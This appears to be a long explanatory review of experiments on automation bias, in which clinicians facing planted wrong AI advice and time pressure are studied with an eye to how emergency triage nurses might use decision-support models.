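Many researchers use the method behind the sham AI that misread 12 chest X-rays. They choose in advance which cases will come with wrong advice, without telling the participants, and compare decisions on those cases with decisions made with correct advice or none. Hospital records rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a working model tends to fail on unusual patients. Clinicians also find these patients difficult, so they might have made the same wrong decision without the advice.

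If A is the share of decisions that are correct, these experiments can measure two effects:

harm of wrong advice = A(no advice) − A(wrong advice)

benefit of right advice = A(right advice) − A(no advice)

Many experiments have no group without advice, so they measure only the combined effect of the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, which is the difference in accuracy A(right advice) − A(wrong advice). A gap of 30 points could mean that wrong advice led clinicians into errors they would not have made alone, or that they would have made those errors anyway and only lacked the help that others received.

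### Errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o alongside the usual references. The researchers offered half of the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors inserted into three of the six. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

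Three graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

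These averages understate the effect on the altered cases. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases, a loss of 14 points over six cases means a loss of 28 points on the three with errors. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted the model. The errors could not have misled the rest, so the loss among those who did consult it may have been nearer 40 points. That is a large loss for physicians who had 12 minutes per case and recent training in spotting such mistakes. GPT-4o's age hardly matters here because the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

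The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the loss came from wrong advice making physicians less accurate than they would have been unaided. Suppose the physicians scored 85% on the three cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 75% unaided, wrong advice lowered their score by 18 points, but if they would have scored 57%, it didn't lower their score at all.

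### The same mistake from a human source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argue that the trial does not isolate automation bias, because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A confident but mistaken note from a colleague may also mislead a physician.

The objection is a good one, and it affects what a hospital should do about the flawed recommendations, though they are just as harmful either way. Warnings about machines might help if physicians trust machines too much, but if they trust any plausible advice, the hospital has to make errors rarer or easier to spot.

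To settle the matter, researchers would need to show other physicians the same right and wrong text under the name of a human expert. The part of the effect that is specific to machines is then

[A(right, AI) − A(wrong, AI)] − [A(right, human) − A(wrong, human)]

A positive result would mean that wrong advice does more harm when it appears to come from a machine. Adding a group without advice would show how much of each gap is harm from the wrong advice. The trial would need about four times as many participants, or roughly 176 physicians instead of 44, to estimate a difference between two differences as precisely as a single difference.

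In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply lowered accuracy under both labels, with no significant difference between them. The radiologists rated the advice labelled as AI lower in quality, but it still lowered their accuracy when it was wrong.

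These results support Zwaan and colleagues, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the label. For the internal and emergency physicians, the 95% interval includes the possibility that the label changed the advice's effect on the odds of a correct diagnosis by up to a factor of three. Individuals also varied widely. When the advice was wrong, 42% of these physicians misdiagnosed both X-rays and 17% diagnosed both correctly. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both and 28% diagnosed both correctly. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up, used the same materials with only correct advice and found higher accuracy when the advice was labeled as coming from AI.

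In another experiment, an AI label made advice less influential. In *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), 372 Danish general practitioners judged written cases of suspected urinary tract infection before and after seeing one more piece of evidence. Some saw the result of a dipstick, a common urine test, while others saw an AI prediction with the same accuracy. The doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third of them largely ignored it.

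This scepticism had a cost, mainly after negative results. The dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than at confirming one. According to figures that Huang and colleagues cite, it is positive in 81% of infected patients and negative in 58% of the others. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the chance to

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.42) = 0.66

and a negative result lowers it to

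0.19 / (0.19 + 0.58) = 0.25

The doctors allowed for this asymmetry with the dipstick but not with the AI. They gave too little weight to the AI's negative results and prescribed antibiotics more often after these than after an equally informative negative dipstick.

They also responded almost as if the two results were independent, even when they saw both and knew that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. This error is likely to matter in triage, because a triage model uses the same vital signs that the nurse reads. If a heart medicine keeps a bleeding patient's pulse normal, the pulse can reassure the nurse twice, directly and through the model's low risk score.

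### Wrong answers about wounds and mammograms

Most of these experiments tested only doctors, but *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) tested 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. The participants judged from photographs of chronic wounds whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge (maceration). They judged six photographs without help and then six with an AI's answer, which was wrong for three. They knew the answers came from an AI but not that some would be wrong.

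Nurses agreed with the AI's wrong answers 39% of the time and physicians 38%, with "not sure" counting as half an agreement. The rate differed more by training than by profession, at 29% among participants with certified training in wound care and 46% among those without it. Not all of this agreement is automation bias. Because the question had only two answers, a clinician who would have misjudged the wound without the AI also counts as having agreed with it.

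In a later paper from the same group, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 clinicians. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high after a correct recommendation as after an incorrect one. For example, if clinicians were right 50% of the time after incorrect recommendations, they would be right about 91% of the time after correct ones. But introducing the AI had no clear overall effect compared with the clinicians' unaided answers.

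That is less discouraging than it sounds. If a model is right with probability q, its net effect on accuracy is

q × benefit − (1 − q) × harm

If half the recommendations were wrong, as in the earlier paper, a net effect near zero means that correct advice helped about as much as wrong advice did harm. The same clinicians would then gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the full benefit from a model that was right 80% of the time.

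However, this projection assumes that clinicians check advice just as carefully when errors are rare. Kücking and colleagues cite research outside health care in which high reliability and long experience with a system increased trust and reduced users' performance. The projection also assumes that errors are no more common in difficult cases. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that its recommendations were better overall than the treatments clinicians had chosen. The advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and for those with a wide range of reasonable treatments, which are the cases where clinicians are least able to notice bad advice.

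The closest parallel to a wrong triage level is a wrong rating on a mammogram, which radiologists score on an ordered scale of suspicion for cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These falls may be so large partly because neighbouring ratings can be hard to tell apart, so a wrong suggestion may not look absurd.

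### A false label that outlasted the evidence

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on whether clinicians can learn from results that an AI is wrong, which would reduce the damage its errors do over time. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the rest as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, a true effect of 50 percentage points.

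The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups of patients. The physicians rated it 69.5 for the high sensitivity group and 51 for the low sensitivity group.

In the other experiment, 118 physicians used a drug that did nothing, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. They gave it to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was zero.

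The physicians' own choices helped to hide the AI's error. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, which left only three untreated patients for comparison. Because they treated so many, the overall recovery rate in that group was about

0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20% ≈ 65%

compared with 48% in the other group. A physician who looked only at these totals would have concluded that the AI was right. Something similar could happen in triage. A patient whom the model places at level 2 gets a bed, closer attention and perhaps more tests, and the number of tests may later look like proof that level 2 was correct.

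The setting was artificial, and the physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label. They probably assumed someone had validated the system, so following it was reasonable at the start. That assumption is a weaker justification for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results. The mistake isn't specific to AI, since members of the public showed the same pattern in an earlier study by the same researchers that didn't explicitly mention AI.

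The physicians' views of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment also followed AI advice that they rated poorly, so a hospital probably can't learn much about whether its staff defer to a tool by asking if they trust it.

### Doctors who overruled the machine

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) found much more resistance. They tested 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. In each of six scenarios, the doctor assessed a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, and the doctor could revise the first choice. Finally, the doctor said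 whether they would stop the AI's doses if the patient were about to receive them automatically. The researchers had invented all the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts cases where doctors did not stop the dose but asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have led to the same result. Comparing 92% with 29% is slightly unfair because the 29% excludes requests for a senior opinion, which doctors made after 36% of the safe recommendations.

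The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. In signal detection terms, with "stop" as the yes answer, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −0.2, which means the doctors distinguished unsafe doses from safe ones fairly well and leaned slightly towards stopping. If 950 of every 1,000 recommendations were safe, doctors acting at these rates would let through eight or nine unsafe ones and stop about 275 safe ones. It's hard to say how much harm those 275 refusals would do, because nobody knows the best doses for a particular patient with sepsis, and the doctors' own first choices varied widely.

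A doctor can also reject advice and still move towards it. The doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of the scenarios after seeing the AI's doses. The weight of advice, meaning the share of the gap between their first dose and the AI's that they closed, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Unsafe doses were usually further from the doctor's first choice, so the same weight could produce a bigger change. For the blood pressure drug, the average shift was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses moved less after unsafe advice. Doctors who moved the most tended to ask for senior help, which would have limited the harm.

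Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more often at the patient, the monitor or the chart. In one of each doctor's two unsafe scenarios, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Only two doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted an unsafe recommendation they had just stopped.

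*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) asked 42 prescribers from 23 UK hospitals whether the patients in 12 written cases could switch from an antibiotic drip to tablets. Each case came with the usual information, either alone or with advice from an AI system. Here too, the prescribers could identify and ignore incorrect advice, and many of their decisions were the same with and without the system.

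Where the system did affect decisions, it made prescribers less likely to switch patients off the drip (odds ratio 0.13, interval 0.03 to 0.50). A 50% chance of switching would fall to about 12%. Staying on the drip continues what the team is already doing and may feel like the cautious choice, so prescribers may need little persuasion to do it. If caution is the reason, triage nurses might accept advice to raise a patient's urgency more readily than advice to lower it. The advice would then correct some under-triage but do little to reduce over-triage.

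### Why some clinicians defer and others resist

The experiments with planted errors differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Wrong advice | Own answer first? | Evidence for checking | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Subtle errors in diagnostic recommendations | Optional | Written case and usual references | Scores 14 points lower |
| Kücking and colleagues | Wrong yes-or-no answer | No | One photograph | Agreed about 39% of the time |
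| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless label | No | Outcomes of 60 patients | Treated according to the label |
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses | Yes | Simulated patient, monitor and chart | Stopped 83% |

The size of the error probably explains the most. Festor and colleagues chose doses that most specialists would consider inappropriate, and acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. Qazi and colleagues deliberately made their errors subtle. Gaube and colleagues provide some evidence within a single experiment. They found large effects of wrong advice on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that readers often overlook, such as behind the heart. But the experiment used only eight X-rays, so other differences between the cases could explain this.

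A triage error is usually small. A nurse will ignore a model that suggests level 5 for a man who can barely breathe. But if it suggests level 3 for the 59-year-old woman with the headache, who should be at level 2, the advice looks like something a competent colleague might choose.

Suppose a model's suggestion is one level too low for 100 of 1,000 patients and three levels too low for five. If nurses catch 40% of the small errors and 90% of the large ones, an average of 60 small errors and 0.5 large ones get through. These figures are invented, but they show why a high rejection rate for extreme advice is weak evidence that a triage tool is safe. Many of those 60 patients could be critically ill and left in the waiting room, because whether a patient is rated level 2 or 3 often determines whether they get a bed.

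Small errors are also harder to correct, even when a nurse suspects them. Physicians in the sepsis experiment often did well by moving one step away from a poor recommendation. But a nurse who doubts a suggested level 3 can't tell from the suggestion whether the patient belongs at level 2 or level 4.

Clinicians are probably also better at resisting wrong advice when they decide before seeing it. The doctors in the simulated ward had already chosen a dose, so an extreme recommendation stood out against it. In the trauma experiment, participants who answered correctly before seeing wrong advice rarely changed their answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming a view.

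But clinicians who answer first tend to keep their wrong judgments as well as their right ones. The trauma participants also kept most of their wrong answers after correct advice, and committing to a dose may partly explain why doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A nurse who settles on level 2 before she sees the model's incorrect level 3 is less likely to change her answer, but if she settles on level 4 and the model correctly suggests level 2, she may not move far enough.

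The chance to check advice at the bedside explains only some of these results. It fits the wound study, where clinicians had only a photograph and, as *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* notes, no objective test easily verifies maceration. But the physicians in the chatbot trial had references and plenty of time, and they still missed many of the errors. The participants who treated fictitious patients had all the evidence they needed, but they saw it one patient at a time and had to keep count. In the simulated ward, the doctors did not go back to the patient or the chart when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have recognised the danger from what they had learned before the advice appeared.

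In triage, therefore, what the nurse has already asked and measured matters. If a suggestion depends on a normal oxygen level, the nurse can easily check it with a finger sensor, and if it depends on a headache that came on gradually, the nurse can easily ask about that. But nothing at the front desk can confirm a prediction that the patient will not deteriorate in the next few hours.

Fluent reasoning is the weakest of the explanations, because advice without it misled people in three studies. The wound study gave clinicians only a short answer, the mammogram experiment only a suggested rating, and the experiment with fictitious patients only a label. The recommendations in the crisis-call experiment were similarly bare. Errors in well-written text may still be harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as a plausible concern, but the studies it covers did not test it directly.

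In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats more directly. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with GPT-4's output as a brief answer, step-by-step reasoning or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 25.0% to 30.6% of cases with the brief answer and 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning. With the ranked list, they matched the model's wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. The lists were only slightly longer than the step-by-step answers, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

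The comparison is rough because the model was wrong about four cases with step-by-step reasoning, five with brief answers and seven with lists, and because some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without the model. Still, it provides no evidence that reasoning makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Reasoning doesn't reliably protect clinicians either, since explanations have not helped physicians recognise biased models, and the antibiotic prescribers used the explanations only 9% of the time. A triage tool that shows only an urgency level could mislead a nurse about as easily as one that also gives reasons.

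None of these experiments separately varied the size of the error and whether clinicians made their own judgment before seeing the advice. A study could give nurses realistic triage cases with suggestions that are wrong by one, two or three levels, and ask half of the nurses to record their own level first. A group without advice would show how many of the errors nurses would have made anyway. Until then, the wound and mammogram studies are probably better guides to how clinicians respond to a one-level error than the simulated ward, where the doctors had chosen their own doses first and the unsafe recommendations were extreme.

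## Experiments under time pressure

Most of the clinicians who were given advice with planted errors had more time than a triage nurse gets. Time pressure could plausibly make a nurse either more or less likely to follow a model's advice.

Checking advice takes time. Suppose the AI advice for the 59-year-old woman with the headache is level 3. To find out whether that is wrong, the nurse has to ask how quickly the pain began and perhaps repeat a measurement, but she can accept level 3 with one click. If the waiting room is full, she has less time and may skip the questions and rely more on the advice.

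But using advice also takes time. If the nurse has already settled on level 4, she has to notice that the model's rating is different, read the explanation and decide whether it is good enough to change her mind. Keeping level 4 is quicker, so in this case time pressure makes her rely on the advice less.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach and colleagues tested this with medical experts on a much narrower task than triage. They asked 28 people who routinely work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long, and they often disagree.

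Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with predictions from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that a bar counted down ten seconds and that the image and the AI's output blurred when a quarter of the time was left. Experts could still answer after the ten seconds.

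The table compares the two conditions. Errors are average distances from the correct percentage, in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Error in those cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Coefficient for the expert's own estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Coefficient for the AI's prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
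| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI reduced the average error in both conditions. The reduction was larger with the time limit (3.1 points versus 1.8), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The two coefficients come from a regression that treats the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's prediction:

final = constant + b₁ × own estimate + b₂ × AI's prediction

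When experts' earlier estimates were the same, an AI prediction ten points higher was associated with a final estimate about 4.1 points higher without a time limit and 4.8 points higher with one. The experts' own earlier estimates had slightly more influence than the AI prediction in both conditions, but the two were almost equal under the time limit.

Reliance is a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

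reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase, so the experts seem to have followed the AI more when they had less time. The change is small, though. If a prediction is 30 points too high, an extra weight of 0.07 raises the final estimate by only about two points. Experience made a larger difference. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, or 0.18 from the bottom to the top.

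Some of the increase may come from ordinary variation in the experts' estimates, because their own estimates were two weeks old. An expert who ignores the AI might say 40% at first and 46% two weeks later simply because people's estimates vary. If the AI predicted 60%, the formula would still give 6 / (14 + 6) = 0.3. Hurried estimates probably vary more, which would raise the measure without any change in reliance on the AI.

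The regression may also overstate the AI's influence on hurried judgments, because the same images seem to have had the time limit in both rounds. A hurried first estimate is a less reliable measure of the expert's opinion of an image, so the regression would give it less weight and shift some of that weight to the AI's prediction. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how much of the change between rounds was noise.

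### Errors that were equally common but larger

Rosbach and colleagues counted negative consultations, in which an expert who was right without AI became wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. For this count, an estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. Negative consultations made up 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%. The opposite change, from wrong to right after a correct prediction, happened 29 times. At this threshold, experts abandoned more right answers than wrong ones, even though the AI lowered their average error. Some of the 38 changes would probably have happened without the AI, since an expert's estimate can easily shift from 27% to 23% over two weeks.

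The time limit did not change how often this happened, but the errors in these cases were larger. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe rather than more frequent. That may be right, but 19 cases per condition is very little evidence. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 17.4 and 20.7, so the standard error of the difference is about

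√(17.4² / 19 + 20.7² / 19) ≈ 6.2

The gap of 8.4 points is only about 1.4 times that, so chance could easily have produced it. The increase in reliance is also too small to explain the gap by itself. The equal counts do not rule out an effect of time pressure on frequency, because they are compatible with a true difference of three or four percentage points in either direction.

The earlier analysis looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that agrees with what one already believes. When an expert's first estimate was wrong, the AI's prediction had a coefficient of 0.60 if it was close to that estimate and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 if it was more than 15 points away. In triage, a nurse who wrongly favours level 3 and sees a model wrongly suggest level 3 has no reason to look again. The negative consultation rate leaves out such cases because her first judgment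 was already wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias, but their evidence mostly shows again that experts relied more on the AI. Among cases where expert and AI erred in the same direction, they related the gap between the AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate to the gap that remained at the end. For every ten points of initial gap, about 6.5 remained without a time limit and 5.6 with one. This corresponds to experts moving about 35% of the way towards the AI without a time limit and 44% with one. To show that confirmation bias weakened, the researchers would have had to measure reliance separately for close and distant predictions in each time condition.

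### Staying with whatever came first

Experiments with lay participants help explain why time pressure might raise reliance in one setting and lower it in another. For *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 47 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants used ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass or fail a class. They saw an AI's prediction from the start, and the researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate.

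Each participant had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In the other cases they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general. However, the experiment had no group without advice, and people with 25 seconds could also read more of the facts, so they might have judged these students better even without seeing the AI's prediction.

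A second experiment, with 479 lay participants, makes extra time look less useful. One group had 25 seconds for cases in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest, while another had 18 seconds for every case. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the first group was right 37.5% of the time and the second 36.4%. People who had 25 seconds and no AI were right in 61.8% of the same cases, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 24 points even when people had 25 seconds. Accuracy was higher, at 43.8%, in a group that had the extra time and also saw a label showing the AI's confidence.

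Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, used the opposite order, with participants answering alone before they saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The participants, who were also not experts, did spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks. They were less likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had less time to make the final decision.

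These results look contradictory, but Mastrianni and colleagues point out that both could come from anchoring. People short of time may stay closer to whatever came first, whether that is the AI's answer or their own. In symbols,

final = first + k × (second − first)

where *k* is the share of the gap that a person covers and grows with the time available. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 60%, the nurse's own reading of the patient suggests 20%, and *k* is 0.5 with enough time and 0.25 without. If she sees the model's number first, she ends at 40% when she has time and 50% when she is hurried. If she makes her own estimate first, she ends at 40% with time and 30% without. The figures are invented, but they show how the same habit can raise or lower reliance.

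The pathologists fit this pattern reasonably well. They had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and had the AI's prediction available while they looked at the image again, so their situation was closer to having the advice first. The timed trauma cases also fit, since participants who had already chosen a wrong answer usually kept it after a correct recommendation. However, there was no untimed condition, so it is unclear how much of this was due to time pressure.

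If this explanation is right, time pressure makes clinicians who answer before seeing the advice more likely to keep their own judgment, whether right or wrong. Answering first may also be slower. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which lay participants under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the advice before giving their first answer.

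### When the first answer is a guess

A face-matching experiment complicates the explanation. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 lay participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the two photos showed the same person, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

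Participants gave their own answers before seeing the system's, and they changed 17.7% of them after viewing the faces for 2 seconds and 14.8% after 10 seconds. People who have already answered would be expected to change fewer answers when time is short, not more. But the researchers limited only the time for viewing the faces, and participants could consider the system's answer for as long as they liked. The shorter viewing time therefore made their first answers worse but didn't reduce the time they had to reconsider them.

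Much of the increase probably occurred because participants with less time made more errors in their first answers, so they disagreed with an accurate system more often and had more occasions to change. The published averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. Participants also switched more often when they were less confident. When the system was right, those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer 30% of the time, while those who had been "definitely" sure switched 6.7% of the time. The figures were almost the same when the system was wrong (33% and 6.7%).

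The shorter viewing time did not significantly increase the number of system errors that participants accepted, but Hua and colleagues caution that the system made only two errors in each condition. Accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong fell more after the 2-second view (by 44% of its initial level) than after the 10-second view (by 31%). An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed a similar pattern, but the effects were not significant.

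The effect of time pressure on a triage nurse may therefore depend on when time runs short. If she has to cut the interview to one minute, the urgency level she assigns is closer to a guess, and she may readily give it up. If she has assessed the patient properly but has only seconds to consider the model's suggestion, she will probably keep her own level.

### The dispute over whether reliance helps

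Researchers who study how people use machines in aviation and security have asked the same question for longer, mostly with non-medical tasks. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They depended more on the aid when they had less time, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

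*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises a related experiment by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. In the 2013 study, the benefit of time pressure was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

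Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people can rely less on automation when time is critical. But in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), time pressure made people worse at the task. In that study, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with 5 or 10 seconds per bag. In half of the trials, they received advice from an aid that was right 85% of the time. Participants detected weapons less well with 5 seconds than with 10, and the aid made their performance worse overall.

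In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task. In what appears to be a summary of this study, Hua and colleagues report that time pressure harmed performance and that a highly reliable aid reduced the harm. This is a more modest benefit than Rice and Keller found, because the aid made up for only part of the lost performance.

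Differences in the quality of the aid could explain much of this conflict. Suppose a person simply adopts the aid's answer in a share *a* of cases and otherwise relies on unaided judgment. If the aid is right with probability *q* and the person with probability *h*, overall accuracy is

a × q + (1 − a) × h

Time pressure raises *a* but lowers *h*. In an invented example, *a* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and *h* falls from 0.80 to 0.75. Accuracy then rises from 83% to 87% with an aid that is right 95% of the time, but falls from 80% to 78% with one that is right 80% of the time, and from 77% to 69% with one that is right 65% of the time. The formula shows why more reliance can help in one experiment and hurt in another. It doesn't explain how people under pressure sometimes did better than the aid alone, or why reliance would fall, as it apparently did in the 2022 paper. One possible reason for that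 fall is the order in which people see the advice.

The luggage experiment also measured how thoroughly people checked. Participants saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered the image piece by piece by moving a small window across it. When the bag contained no weapon, they uncovered less of the image with 5 seconds than with 10. Ruling out a weapon requires searching the whole bag, whereas people can stop once they find one.

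Triage has the same asymmetry. One question can reveal that a headache came on suddenly, but ruling out every dangerous cause takes many. A nurse may lose little by accepting a model's wrong suggestion of level 2 without a full check, but to catch a wrong suggestion of level 4, she may need to ask questions she has no time for.

### From a countdown to a waiting room

The timed pathology task resembles triage in that the participants were trained professionals doing a familiar task, they made quick estimates without an agreed procedure, and the AI's errors were real. But all the evidence was in one image. A triage nurse gathers much of her evidence by asking questions and taking measurements, so a shortage of time affects what she knows as well as how carefully she thinks, and she may never learn the fact that would have shown the model to be wrong.

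Time pressure in experiments also differs from time pressure in practice. Rosbach and colleagues note that in practice it comes from the number of cases waiting rather than from a countdown on each one, and that tiredness and workplace relations add to it. A nurse with a queue can take longer over one patient, but the others then wait longer.

The second student experiment comes closer to this trade-off because Rastogi and colleagues planned it around a fixed total time. Students had 25 seconds for half of the cases and 10 seconds for the other half, an average of 17.5. A triage department could do something similar. If a nurse has 30 minutes for ten patients and the model is unsure about four of them, she could spend just over five minutes on each of those four and 90 seconds on each of the others.

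The results give little reason to expect much from dividing the time differently, since overall accuracy was about 61% to 62% in every arrangement. People who had only 10 seconds for the AI's confident predictions, without being told why, agreed with them 84% of the time, compared with 88% for those who had about 18 seconds for every case. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending the longer periods on the AI's weakest cases made the AI look worse than it was.

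None of these experiments interrupted the participants, although interruptions are common at triage. A nurse who returns to the screen after answering a colleague may read the model's urgency level before she remembers where she was in her own assessment. If people under pressure stay with whichever judgment came first, an interruption could have the same effect as showing the advice first, even when the software had already asked for her judgment. That is speculation, but researchers could test it cheaply by interrupting participants during half of the cases in a simulated triage interview.

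None of the experiments described so far varied both the wording of the advice and the time limit with clinicians. The crisis-call experiment had no time limit, and the trauma experiment had one for every participant. The pathology experiment varied the time limit but always presented the advice the same way, as a percentage with example cells and optional coloured dots on the image.

It is unknown whether time pressure makes the wording of AI advice matter more. It might increase the influence of a recommendation, which a nurse can act on at once, and reduce that of a score, which she still has to interpret. But a hurried nurse might also treat any red flag as an instruction, which would shrink the difference between the formats. An experiment could test this by giving triage nurses either a flag or a recommendation, with and without a realistic queue. Each group would need to receive both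 correct and incorrect advice so that researchers could tell whether greater reliance helped or harmed patients.

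## What happens in hospitals that use these systems

In an experiment, researchers know what advice each clinician received and often what the clinician thought beforehand. Hospitals that already use triage software have far more cases, with real patients and queues, but many record only the software's suggestion and the nurse's final triage level.

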